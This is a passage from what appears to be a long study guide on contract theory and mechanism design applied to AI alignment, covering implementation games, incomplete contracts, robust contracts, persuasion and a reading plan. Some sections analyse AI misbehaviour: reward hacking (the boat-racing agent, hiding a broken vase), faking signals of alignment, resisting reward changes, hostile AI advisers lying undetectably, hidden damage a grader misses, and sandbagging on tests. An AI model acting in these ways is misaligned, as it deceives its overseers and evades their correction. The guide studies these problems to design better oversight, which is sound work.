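If the cost is 1, the supplier earns 0 or 3 by reporting 1, depending on the buyer's report, and −1 or 2 by reporting 2. If the cost is 2, it earns −3 or −1 by reporting 1, and −1 or 0 by reporting 2. The supplier therefore does better by being honest, whatever the buyer reports, and the buyer then does best by being honest too. The buyer's average profit is 3.25, the same as if she could prove the cost in court. If only the supplier knew the cost, the best menu would earn her 2.5 on average.

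The entries for conflicting reports need care. If the court cancelled the trade whenever the reports differed, both parties might report 2 when the cost was 1, and neither could gain by changing its report alone. Laffont and Martimort prove that suitable entries exist in their two-type model.

Simultaneous reports can't always guarantee the price the parties want. Suppose a good is worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer, and the parties want the price to equal that value so that the seller has a reason to invest in quality. If a pair of reports is an equilibrium that sets a price of 10 when the good is worth 10, it is still an equilibrium when the good is worth 14, because the seller cares only about money and the buyer wants the good even more.

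The solution is subgame-perfect implementation, which uses a game with several steps. Each party must choose its best move at every step, including steps that the game never reaches if everyone is honest. Moore and Rafael Repullo designed such games in 1988, and Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through one:

1. The buyer reports the value. If she reports 14, she pays 14 and the game ends.
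2. If she reports 10, the seller can accept that price, which also ends the game, or challenge her.
3. If he challenges, she pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may buy the good for 6.
4. If she buys, the seller receives the fine as well as the 6. If she refuses, he pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer reports 10. If the seller challenges, she gains 8 by buying and only 7 on average from the coin toss, so she buys. The seller then collects 15 instead of 10, so he challenges. The lie leaves the buyer with −1 instead of the 0 she would get from honesty. If the good is worth 10, she gains 4 by buying and 5 on average from the coin toss, so she would refuse to buy after a challenge. The seller would then have to pay the fine, so he accepts her report. In equilibrium, everyone tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

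Maskin and Tirole use games like this to prove what they call the irrelevance theorem. Being unable to describe future circumstances does not make the parties worse off if they can predict their possible payoffs, a court can check which actions are feasible, and they can commit not to renegotiate. The contract must also be welfare-neutral, meaning it treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that affect nobody's payoff. Maskin (2002) points out in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that the parties may still do worse than with a contract that covers every circumstance, since other obstacles remain.

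Maskin and Tirole use an example to show why welfare-neutrality matters. A widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if not, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour could pay for blue widgets. But if nobody foresaw the colours, no later game can use them, because neither party's interests depend on colour once the widget exists. The same applies to most hidden-action problems, where pay depends on evidence of effort. An overseer of AI systems therefore has to decide in advance which evidence of a model's conduct will count, even if she can settle the value of its results later.

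### Renegotiation and small doubts

The games depend on threats that the parties would rather not carry out. Suppose the buyer has lied about a good worth 14 and the seller has challenged her. She should buy, since buying gives her 8 and refusing gives her 7. But if she refuses, the seller owes 9 to an outsider, and both parties would prefer to keep that money between them. If she can bargain for more than 1 of the 9, she refuses, and an honest challenge fails.

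Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could publicly register their contract with a clause that lets whoever reveals a secret second contract collect a large sum from the other. Neither could then trust the other to keep such a contract secret. If the parties dislike risk, a fine of random size can also replace the payment to the outsider. Hart notes that ownership matters again if both parties are indifferent to risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate, but he isn't comfortable with assumptions that strong.

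Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues found that step-by-step games can also fail when the parties are slightly unsure of the value. Suppose both values are equally likely, and each party sees a signal of the true one. The seller's signal is wrong about once in a hundred times and the buyer's about once in ten thousand. If the seller expects honesty and hears a report of 10 after his own signal showed 14, he will be about 99% sure that his signal was wrong, so he won't challenge. The buyer can therefore report 10 whatever her signal, and honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Making the errors smaller doesn't help. More generally, if simultaneous reports can't achieve a rule, every step-by-step game for it has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts.

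*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, responds that this general result allows for more kinds of doubt than people typically have, since they usually know their own preferences better than others do. But the buyer in the example does know her own value better than the seller does, and honest reporting still fails. People also play these games imperfectly. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment with one such game, which found a substantial number of lies even when both sides knew the value exactly.

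The VoxEU essay argues that replies about robustness miss the main point. Parties could hire a mediator to work out what each stands to gain, so the theory has to explain why that wouldn't work either. Hart changed his approach in response to this objection. He knows of no real contract that uses such a game, and concludes that people are not fully rational. In his later work with Moore, a party who feels badly treated does the minimum that the contract allows. In experiments, buyers often chose a fixed price over a flexible one and earned more with it, because sellers resented buyers who used their discretion to pay less.

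Some of these objections are weaker for AI systems. A developer can fine a model by reducing its reward, without spending anything, and she can prevent side deals if she controls every channel between the models. Doubts about the facts are harder to remove, since two models with different training or context will rarely be certain of the same things.

The irrelevance theorem also doesn't cover parties who can't predict their payoffs, which may be the more realistic case for advanced AI. Economists have models of people who know they may have overlooked something, but in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) saw hurdles to using these models in contract theory.

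### Is a reward function an incomplete contract?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, brought this theory to alignment. Their argument has five steps:

1. A reward function does for an AI agent what a contract does for a human one, by fixing what the agent gets in each situation.
2. Nobody can write a complete contract, and similar obstacles keep designers from writing a complete reward function.
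3. Once the written reward differs from what people want, the agent and the people have a conflict of interest.
4. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms supply the missing terms.
5. AI agents will therefore also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions.

The analogy between reward functions and incomplete contracts is imperfect, because a contract can leave a question open for whoever holds the control rights to decide, while a reward function assigns a value to every outcome. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets exactly zero reward for breaking a vase on the way. The reward leaves a question open only if the agent treats it as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss such agents, which may value human correction because it improves their estimate of the designer's intent.

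The claim that designers can't anticipate everything is much easier to accept. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled the targets without ever finishing the race. But an objection like Maskin and Tirole's applies here too. A designer who can recognise a good result doesn't have to describe it in advance, because she can reward whatever she approves of afterwards, which is roughly how training on human feedback works. Nonverifiable facts are the more lasting problem, because feedback can supply terms that nobody foresaw or had time to write, but not terms that depend on something the evaluator can't check.

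Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that designers choose an AI agent's goals, so the relationship is cooperative in principle. They argue that a conflict of interest arises once training begins with a reward that is slightly wrong. Their argument assumes that the agent ends up pursuing the reward it was given. If its preferences instead emerge from training in ways the developer can't see, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, even a perfect reward function might not prevent a conflict, in which case the gap in the contract would explain only part of misalignment.

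The vase also illustrates how norms fill gaps. A worker paid by the box will walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty. This is a convincing description of people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* also points out that norms depend on context. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody minds a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred. A fixed rule against breaking things would therefore be a poor substitute for understanding what a community would condemn.

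The conclusion is the weakest step, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call it a conjecture. It requires an AI agent to predict what people would condemn and to treat that as a reason not to act. Training on human writing has made the prediction much easier than it was in 2018. Getting the agent to act on it properly is still hard, because a penalty for predicted disapproval is itself a reward function, and an agent could reduce the penalty by hiding the broken vase. People's reliance on norms also doesn't imply that every robust solution must use them, since a developer could also limit what the agent can do.

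### What the analogy has produced

The paper borrows results from economics, including the one on how imperfect measures distort effort, and suggests how they might apply to AI. It contains no theorem of its own about AI.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" adds little with its use of property rights. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as giving a robot the true human utility function, which restates the goal of alignment without explaining how to reach it. The original theory of property rights also assumes that the parties invest and then bargain. If a model can't bargain and has no investment to protect, then under the theory the developer gets all the control.

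A model of authority that Philippe Aghion and Tirole published in 1997 is more promising. It separates the right to decide from the knowledge needed to decide well. Suppose an agent gains 10 if its project goes ahead, but finding the project takes effort equivalent to a loss of 6. If a well-informed overseer will block the project half the time, the agent expects to gain only 5 and doesn't search. It searches only if the overseer blocks at most 40% of projects. Better-informed oversight can therefore leave the agent less informed. Researchers could test whether this happens with AI agents, but the argument applies only to an agent that treats the effort of searching as a loss and cares which project goes ahead.

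The paper makes two other suggestions about AI systems that can resist changes to their rewards. The first is that willingness to ask for human input might signal alignment, since a misaligned system loses more from human intervention than an aligned one does. A misaligned system could fake this signal by asking only when the answer hardly matters to it. The second is that a system that can resist changes might have to be compensated before it accepted a new reward, and its original reward would determine how much compensation it needed. The paper doesn't specify the moves, payoffs and beliefs that could turn these ideas into theorems.

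The organiser of a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety assigned the paper alongside a much longer work by Hadfield-Menell, and later judged that the paper had added little. That judgement is fair for readers looking for techniques. Later work has used the paper mainly to frame questions. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) adopts its analogy in an argument about social norms, and both *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) and UK AISI's agenda cite it. The paper is short and worth an hour for the questions it raises, but readers who want to answer them will need a textbook.

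### What to read in the textbooks

Hart's lecture is the best introduction. In about twenty pages, with very little algebra, it covers ownership, Maskin and Tirole's objection, and Hart's own change of mind.

| Chapters | Strongest on | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Dewatripont 11 and 12 | Ownership, authority and financial control, then contracts on unverifiable facts | Slow practice with small message games |
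| Laffont and Martimort 6 | Message games for one principal and one agent | Control rights; hold-up comes only later, in 9.4 |
| Salanié 7 | A short account of hold-up and whether contracts can solve it | Exercises, intermediate steps |

Laffont and Martimort's chapter is the easiest to follow for readers who have finished their chapter 2, because it reuses the same supplier and changes only who knows the cost. The sections to work through are 6.3 and 6.4 in print (6.4 and 6.5 in the free draft), and a good exercise is to rebuild the table of reports using different costs.

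Bolton and Dewatripont's textbook is worth more time for researchers interested in shutdown, oversight or permissions. Chapter 11 covers the theory of control rights, and chapter 12 covers when contracts can replace them. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* (2017) also recommends the book as an overview of the literature that followed from the two economists' work. Salanié's chapter, like his others, is best kept for revision.

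All three books predate the result on small doubts. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues explain it with the 14-and-10 example in the second section of their 2012 article. A reader who can follow the game above can follow that section.

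## Robust contracts and information design: material newer than most of the textbooks

Most of the models so far assume that the principal knows things about the agent, such as its possible actions or how likely each type is. Robust mechanism design and robust contract theory drop some of these assumptions and study rules that still work in the worst case. Information design holds payoffs fixed and changes what information a party sees.

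The textbooks by Laffont and Martimort (2002), Bolton and Dewatripont (2005), and Salanié (2005) predate nearly all of the work on robust contracts and information design. Bergemann and Morris published the paper that started robust mechanism design in 2005, Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011, and Carroll published his theorem on linear contracts in 2015. Novikov lists robust design and information design among the branches that emerged between 2006 and 2026.

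### Not knowing what the agents believe

Chapter 10 of Börgers covers a designer who doesn't know what the agents believe about one another. It avoids assuming such knowledge because mechanisms that use it can be very powerful and very fragile.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example for AI agents that is similar to a 1988 result by Crémer and McLean. If rewards are free and unbounded, and agents of different types hold different beliefs about each other, the designer can bring about any outcome she wants by scoring each agent on how well the beliefs that go with its reported type predict the other agent's report.

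Suppose a cautious model assigns probability 0.6 to its partner being cautious, and a reckless model assigns 0.4. The designer turns each reported type into the matching forecast and pays K times the Brier score. A reckless model that reports being cautious then loses (0.6 − 0.4)²K, or 0.04K. If lying would otherwise gain it 1, any K above 25 makes honesty the better choice. But if the reckless model actually assigns 0.55, its belief is closer to the cautious forecast than to its own. With K at 25, lying then earns it an extra 0.5 from the score.

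Börgers's chapter covers mechanisms that have to work whatever the agents believe. When each agent knows its own value for the outcome, such a mechanism often has to give every agent a dominant strategy, such as bidding honestly in a second-price auction. The chapter doesn't cover unknown actions.

Robustness also weakens the revelation principle, which relies on the designer working out what message each type would send. With several agents, those messages usually depend on beliefs she doesn't know. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows how large the loss can be when a buyer and a seller each have a private value. If a coin toss decides which of them proposes a take-it-or-leave-it price, they achieve at least half the gains from trade that the best mechanism for known distributions would. No mechanism that asks for their values and makes honesty optimal can guarantee any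 fixed fraction of those gains.

"Worst case" has several meanings too. Hartline compares three of them for a seller who knows only the minimum and maximum of a buyer's value. The figures below are for values between 1 and 100.

| What the seller protects | Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of the best possible revenue | Largest shortfall from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Always 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
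| Share | Random, from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Shortfall | Random, from about 37 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 37 |

The worst case is the poorest buyer if the seller wants to guarantee a minimum revenue, but the richest if the seller wants to limit the shortfall from the best achievable revenue. Hartline prefers to guarantee a share of the best achievable revenue because that guarantee is useful at any scale. A developer who fears a catastrophe has more reason to protect an absolute minimum, as Carroll's theorem does.

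### A guarantee against unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models a principal who knows some, but not all, of the agent's possible actions. Suppose she knows just one, which has expected output F and costs the agent c, with F greater than c. The agent may have any other actions. Output, costs and payments are never negative, and both parties are risk-neutral.

If she pays the agent a share α of the output, she can reason as follows:

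1. The agent could earn αF − c from the known action, so it will choose another action only if that earns at least as much.
2. Since no action has a negative cost, the agent's expected pay is at least αF − c.
3. For every unit the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α.

She is therefore sure of at least

((1 − α)/α)(αF − c) = F + c − αF − c/α.

This is highest when αF = c/α, which gives a share of √(c/F) and a guarantee of (√F − √c)².

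If F is 4 and c is 1, the best share is one half, which guarantees the principal 1. In the worst case, the agent also has a free action with an expected output just above 2 and slightly prefers it to the known action. If the principal knew that idling was the only alternative, she could offer a quarter of the output and keep 3. Without that knowledge, a share of a quarter guarantees her nothing, because the agent earns nothing from the known action and would switch to any free action that produced a little output.

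More complicated contracts can't improve the guarantee, and some do much worse. Suppose output can be 0, 4 or 8, and the known action produces these with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. A bonus paid only for an output of 8 guarantees the principal at most 0.17, because the agent might have a free action that occasionally produces 8 and otherwise nothing.

Carroll proves the general result with a geometric argument. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, give a shorter proof that uses linear programming. Take any contract w, and let U be what the agent can earn under it from the known actions. An adversary picks an action that minimises the principal's payoff, subject to the agent earning at least U. The dual program chooses numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ to maximise λU + μ, subject to

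λw(y) + μ ≤ y − w(y) for every output y.

At the solution, λU + μ equals the principal's guarantee. She can raise each payment until the constraint holds with equality, which gives a payment of (y − μ)/(1 + λ), a straight line in y. The agent earns at least as much as before, so neither U nor the guarantee falls. She can then drop any fixed payment from the line, because it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The resulting linear contract is at least as good as the original.

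Carroll shows that the result still holds with a participation constraint, and that offering the agent a menu of contracts doesn't help the principal. But the result depends on limited liability, without which the principal in the example could sell the project to the agent for 3 and be sure of that amount.

The principal can raise her guarantee by choosing the share at random. Carroll left open which random contract is best, and Kambhampati and colleagues found it. When F is 4 and c is 1, the principal draws a share between 0 and about 62%, with higher shares more likely, and her guarantee rises from 1 to about 1.53. The agent sees the share before it acts, but the improvement requires that its list of actions doesn't depend on the draw. If a model looked for new exploits after learning its reward rule, the guarantee would fall back to Carroll's.

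### When an unknown action can do serious harm

The third step of the argument fails if output can be negative, because the agent then doesn't share in the principal's losses. Suppose the share is still one half and the agent has an unknown free action that yields 5 or −100 with equal chance. The agent receives 2.5 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 1.25. It takes this gamble because the known action earns it only 1. The principal gets 2.5 or −100, an average of −48.75.

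Carroll's theorem still holds in a formal sense. If the worst possible output is −L, the best contract pays the agent a share of y + L, so that even the worst outcome costs the agent something compared with the others. The principal's guarantee becomes

(√(F + L) − √c)² − L.

With L at 100, she pays the agent about 10.2 for an output of 4. Her best guarantee is a loss of about 15.4, so she would do better not to hire the agent. The guarantee is positive only if L is below (F − c)²/(4c), which is 2.25 in this example.

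An agent that benefits from an action for its own reasons causes a similar problem. If unknown actions can give it a private benefit of up to b, the guarantee without sabotage is the same as if the known action cost c + b. A possible benefit of 1 lowers the guarantee from 1 to 0.34, and a possible benefit of 3 removes it. Carroll says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a lot from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output.

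Rewards for a trained model are free, so the developer can set the reward equal to y + 100. An output of −100 then earns 0, and an output of 4 earns 104. The agent compares actions by their expected output minus its own cost. The known action scores 3 on this measure, so any action the agent prefers must have an expected output of at least 3, and the agent no longer prefers the gamble above.

This works only if the grader detects the damage. A free action might yield 7 or −100 with equal chance. If the grader records −100 as 0, the action looks worth 3.5 on average, so the agent takes it and the developer loses 46.5 on average. For AI systems, hidden damage and unknown preferences are therefore more serious obstacles than limited liability.

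UK AISI asks for the best mechanism when reducing the chance of harm also makes the model less useful. A theorem that answered this would have to allow for unknown actions that cause large losses, and for tools other than payments, such as restricting access. It would also have to show that the principal can do better than not using the agent. Some limit on the damage or its probability seems necessary, since no payment rule can guarantee much against an agent that can cause unlimited harm undetected.

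In the example, suppose a sandbox lowers the known action's expected output from 4 to 3 but limits the worst loss to 0.5. The guarantee is then about 0.26, compared with a loss of 15.4 without the sandbox.

### Recent work on the gap

No direct repair of Carroll's result seems to have appeared by December 2026. Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the designer prohibit actions, which they model as a reward of minus infinity. But their designer knows every action any agent could take and is unsure only which of them a particular agent can carry out. She also has a probability for each type, so she maximises an average rather than a guaranteed minimum. Her prohibitions cover only sabotage she has thought of, not the unforeseen actions that make Carroll's problem hard.

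*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) comes closer to modeling the trade-off between usefulness and harm. A designer decides which patient attributes to show an AI that may be helpful or hostile, then treats patients based on its report. A correct treatment is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and no treatment 0. The designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment and shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%.

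In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller one does. This report matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. With no AI, she would treat nobody and get 0.

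She protects herself by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment, an attribute that picks out 1% of patients lets a hostile AI cause the wrong treatment for at most that 1%. This also limits how much a helpful AI can add. Fudenberg and Liang work out the best trade-offs the designer can achieve between best-case and worst-case outcomes. Their result doesn't cover an agent that can act on its own, because their AI only gives advice and no single mistake is catastrophic.

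Other work extends the case for linear contracts to settings without sabotage. Dütting and colleagues describe a version in which the principal knows every action's cost and expected reward but not the full distribution of outcomes. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) also assumes partial knowledge of the distributions and proves that linear contracts remain optimal when the agent has several tasks. For teams, Zuo finds that if any agent's pay isn't a straight-line function of output, the only robust equilibrium is one in which nobody works.

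The result can fail if the principal knows more about her agents. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) proves that if she knows that they are identical and that their successes are independent, each agent's pay should depend on the others' performance as well as its own. Copies of one AI model are identical but tend to make the same mistakes, so they meet only the first condition.

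Carroll also assumes that the principal and the agent agree on the risks of any action. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, but its principal knows the true risks and has a finite list of models that the agent might be using.

### Persuasion, cheap talk, disclosure and delegation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of persuasion, a prosecutor (the sender) wants every defendant convicted, while a judge (the receiver) wants the right verdict. Both initially think a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 0.5.

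*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out the order of events. Before learning anything, the sender commits to a rule for how the evidence will depend on the truth. The receiver knows this rule, sees the resulting evidence, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and acts.

The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Incriminating evidence then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor therefore wins 60% of his cases, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows exactly how the investigation works.

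The prosecutor can't do better, because the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty has to average 0.3 across all cases, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5. At most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases can therefore end in conviction. The judge gains nothing from the evidence, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without looking at it.

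The other three models change who can commit and what anyone can prove:

- **Cheap talk.** The prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty but can only assert it. He would say "guilty" in every case, so the judge ignores him and acquits.
- **Disclosure.** He has proof of the truth, which he can withhold but not forge, and the judge knows that he has it. He presents proof of guilt whenever he can. If he stays silent, she infers that the defendant is innocent.
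- **Delegation.** The judge commits in advance to a set of permitted verdicts and lets the prosecutor choose. He would always choose conviction, so she permits only acquittal.

| Model | Who commits | What the prosecutor can prove | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The prosecutor, to an investigation | Whatever the investigation finds | 60% |
| Cheap talk | Nobody | Nothing | 0% |
| Disclosure | Nobody | The truth, if he wants to | 30% |
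| Delegation | The judge, to permitted verdicts | Nothing | 0% |

The conclusion about disclosure depends on the judge knowing that the prosecutor has proof. Otherwise, the prosecutor may be silent because he has nothing to show. Evaluators have the same problem when a model fails a test, since they may not know whether it was unable to pass or chose not to.

Cheap talk and delegation are more useful when the parties' interests partly agree. In the task from the section on hidden information, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent sees. If the agent wants an action 0.1 higher than the right one, then in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk it can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The principal then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, and her average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. If she instead lets the agent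 choose any action up to 0.9, the error is 0.009. Cheap talk conveys nothing if the agent wants an action 0.25 or more above the right one.

The right model for an AI system depends on what people can check. An unsupported claim about its own intentions is cheap talk, while a proof that a computer can verify is disclosure. Persuasion might describe a fixed system that evaluators can question many times, because they can learn how its answers relate to the truth, but only if it answers the same way when nobody is testing it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that free-form text allows so many possible messages that nobody can compute the exact Bayesian update the theory requires.

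UK AISI also asks whether the receiver can get a manipulative sender to reveal more. In the courtroom example, the judge can if she is able to commit to a standard of proof in advance. Suppose she announces that she will convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best response is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and about 5% of innocent ones. The judge now reaches the right verdict in about 97% of cases, up from 70%. But to keep her commitment, she would have to acquit someone who is 80% likely to be guilty, even though she would prefer to convict after seeing the evidence. An overseer who demands strong evidence from a model would face the same temptation to accept weaker evidence.

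### What to read on robustness and information

The older books do cover communication without commitment. Chapter 5 of Bolton and Dewatripont covers disclosure, and Salanié's chapter 4, on signalling, includes costless signals, or cheap talk. Salanié also classifies problems by whether the informed party moves first. In their monograph, Dütting and colleagues use this classification to place Bayesian persuasion beside screening and hidden action, which helps connect persuasion to the rest of the theory.

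Carroll's 2015 article is still the best starting point for robust contracts. Its first section contains the model, the proof and a frank discussion of the assumptions. *Robust Incentives for Effort*, also by Carroll, is a shorter review of the same line of work. His 2019 survey is much broader, and Hartline recommends it as an extensive review of robustness in economics. Hartline's article, due to appear in the *Annual Review of Economics* in August 2027, is the most recent survey, but it covers auctions and trade, not hidden action.

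The standard survey of information design is Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design: A Unified Perspective* (2019). Dughmi's 2017 survey covers the algorithmic side, and recent work such as *Persuasion by Parts* (2026) still cites it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas on senders whose messages must consist of real evidence.

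| Topic | Best starting point | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown beliefs | Börgers 10 | Carroll's 2019 survey |
| Unknown actions | Carroll, section I | Kambhampati and colleagues, section 3 |
| Persuasion | Kamenica and Gentzkow | Bergemann and Morris's 2019 survey |
| Cheap talk | Salanié 4 | Crawford and Sobel |
| Disclosure | Bolton and Dewatripont 5 | Milgrom |
| Delegation without payments | Holmström's 1984 paper | The sandbagging example in Bergemann and colleagues |

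## A study plan for a machine learning researcher

A machine learning researcher can probably reach working fluency in contract theory and mechanism design with about 85 hours of study. The first 15 hours are for an overview, and the other 70 are for learning to solve models and read proofs. Nobody has timed this plan, so all the hours below are estimates.

### Filling the gaps

A machine learning researcher usually knows probability, convex optimisation and bandit algorithms, and can program. Linear programming duality already covers most of the mathematics of hidden action with a finite list of actions. Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a given part of the problem, and this habit can mislead because in contract theory the principal chooses the payments, which are separate from what she wants.

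The biggest gap is usually Bayesian games, in which each player knows its own type but has only beliefs about the others'. A strategy is a plan for every type a player might have, and a best response averages over the other players' types. Mailath's free textbook covers these games. A good test is to solve the first-price auction from the section on hidden information with three bidders instead of two. In the solution, each bidder bids two thirds of her value.

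Readers also need practice in working out which constraints bind. They know that a solver returns a positive multiplier only for a constraint that holds with equality, but economists find these constraints by argument. Readers can connect the two approaches by writing the buyer's two-type menu as a quadratic program, checking which multipliers are positive, and explaining each one in words. The number of incentive constraints grows with the square of the number of types. The review notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Microeconomic Theory IV* (2017) explain how to reduce that number using single crossing, the condition that one type always gains more than another from an extra unit. The designer then has to check only that no type wants to imitate its neighbours.

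Economists' conventions take less time to learn. Three terms for timing come up often. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows their type, "interim" means after each agent has learned its own, and "ex post" means after everyone knows everything. Timing can change results. For example, the supplier who signed before learning its cost earned no rent because it only had to break even ex ante.

### A reading group without a textbook

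In August 2022, Rubi Hudson, then an economics doctoral student, started an online reading group on mechanism design for AI safety. In *Announcing*, Hudson (2022) explained that little work connected the two fields, partly because few researchers knew both and partly because few problems were ready to work on. Members were to spend about eight hours a week for twelve weeks, or about 96 hours in total. They covered sixteen papers, which fall into four groups.

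| Subject | Weeks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI goals, agency and control | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 | Hadfield-Menell's long work on principals and agents, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, *Discovering Agents*, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, *Corrigibility*, *The Off-Switch Game*, Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict |
| Mechanism design | 3, 8, 10 | *Decision Scoring Rules*, *Investment Incentives in Truthful Approximation Mechanisms*, *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* |
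| Learning agents that influence or signal to each other | 5, 11 | *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, *The Good Shepherd*, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, *Emergent Cover Signaling* |
| Decision theory | 12 | *Functional Decision Theory* |

The list contains no textbook, and only three of the papers are mainly about mechanism design. That suited the people Hudson expected to join, mostly economics doctoral students with some reading in AI safety. A machine learning researcher lacks the economics background, and none of the papers teaches the basic models of hidden action or screening. Hudson also noted that the order hardly mattered after the second week, so the list doesn't build skills in sequence as a course does.

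Besides *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hudson suggests dropping *The Good Shepherd*, which repeats most of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. The group skipped sections 3 and 4 of *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* because they report experiments on people. Hadfield-Menell's work is several papers joined together, so Hudson put it first to give members time to read it before the group met.

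By October 2024 the list had grown by another eleven meetings and twelve papers, including work on eliciting honest answers from small groups, on AI systems that optimise only partially, and on the shutdown problem. *Mechanism Design for AI Safety* (Hudson, 2023) also announced a retreat to write a research agenda.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is the paper on the list most worth reading. It studies an agent that both recommends an action and forecasts the result. Rewarding this agent for accuracy gives it a reason to make outcomes predictable. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 10, and another has a 99% chance of producing a result worth 1. Under a Brier score, the agent expects to score −0.25 if it recommends the first action and about −0.01 if it recommends the second. It therefore recommends the second, although the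 first is worth about five times as much on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the reward can safely depend only on the expected value the agent reports for its recommended action. One way to do this is to sell the agent shares in the project at a rising price. Let the price of an extra share be 10 times the fraction the agent already owns. If the project is worth 5 on average, the agent buys half of it and makes 1.25. If the project is worth 0.99, the agent buys about a tenth and makes 0.05. The agent now prefers the better action, and we can infer what it thinks the action is worth from the number of shares it buys.

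This result is easier to follow after the material on scoring rules, and *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* is easier after the step-by-step games about facts no court can verify. The reading group's list is therefore better as later reading than as a starting point.

### The first pass: about 15 hours

The first pass is for someone deciding whether the subject will help their research:

1. The introduction by Dütting and colleagues, including coding the linear programs (4 hours)
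2. Laffont and Martimort, sections 2.1 to 2.6 and 2.9, on two-type menus and the revelation principle (5 hours)
3. The first three sections of Holmström and Milgrom's article on several tasks (2.5 hours)
4. Hart's lecture on incomplete contracts (1.5 hours)
5. The first section of Carroll's 2015 article on robust contracts (2 hours)

Hidden action comes first because it uses mathematics the reader already knows. Colombo's doctoral syllabus in *Microeconomics* also teaches hidden action before hidden information, the reverse of the order in Laffont and Martimort. After the first pass, a reader should be able to follow the model and main result of most papers in this area, but probably not check the proofs.

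### The core: about 70 hours

The core costs about 60 to 80 hours, depending on how many exercises the reader does.

| Reading | Hours | Exercise before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Martimort 4.1–4.6 and 5.1 | 14 | Program the three-action example and vary the agent's temperature |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 4.4 and 4.5 | 6 | Find a case where the first-order condition picks the wrong effort |
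| Stole on teams and several tasks, then Laffont and Martimort 5.2 | 8 | Work out what ten agents lose by sharing output equally |
| Laffont and Martimort 2.11, 2.12, 3.1, 3.5 and 3.6 | 12 | Add an audit to the two-type menu |
| Mailath on Bayesian games | 6 | Solve the three-bidder auction |
| Börgers 2 to 4 | 16 | Show why two people who share a cost of 10 can miss a project worth 24 |
| Laffont and Martimort 6.3, 6.4 and 7.1 | 8 | Rebuild the table of reports with new costs |

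These figures are based on a pace of roughly three to five pages an hour, including exercises. Section numbers for Laffont and Martimort refer to the printed book. For more practice, the manual by Campbell and colleagues has worked solutions to the exercises in Bolton and Dewatripont, and the MIT course page has free problem sets with solutions.

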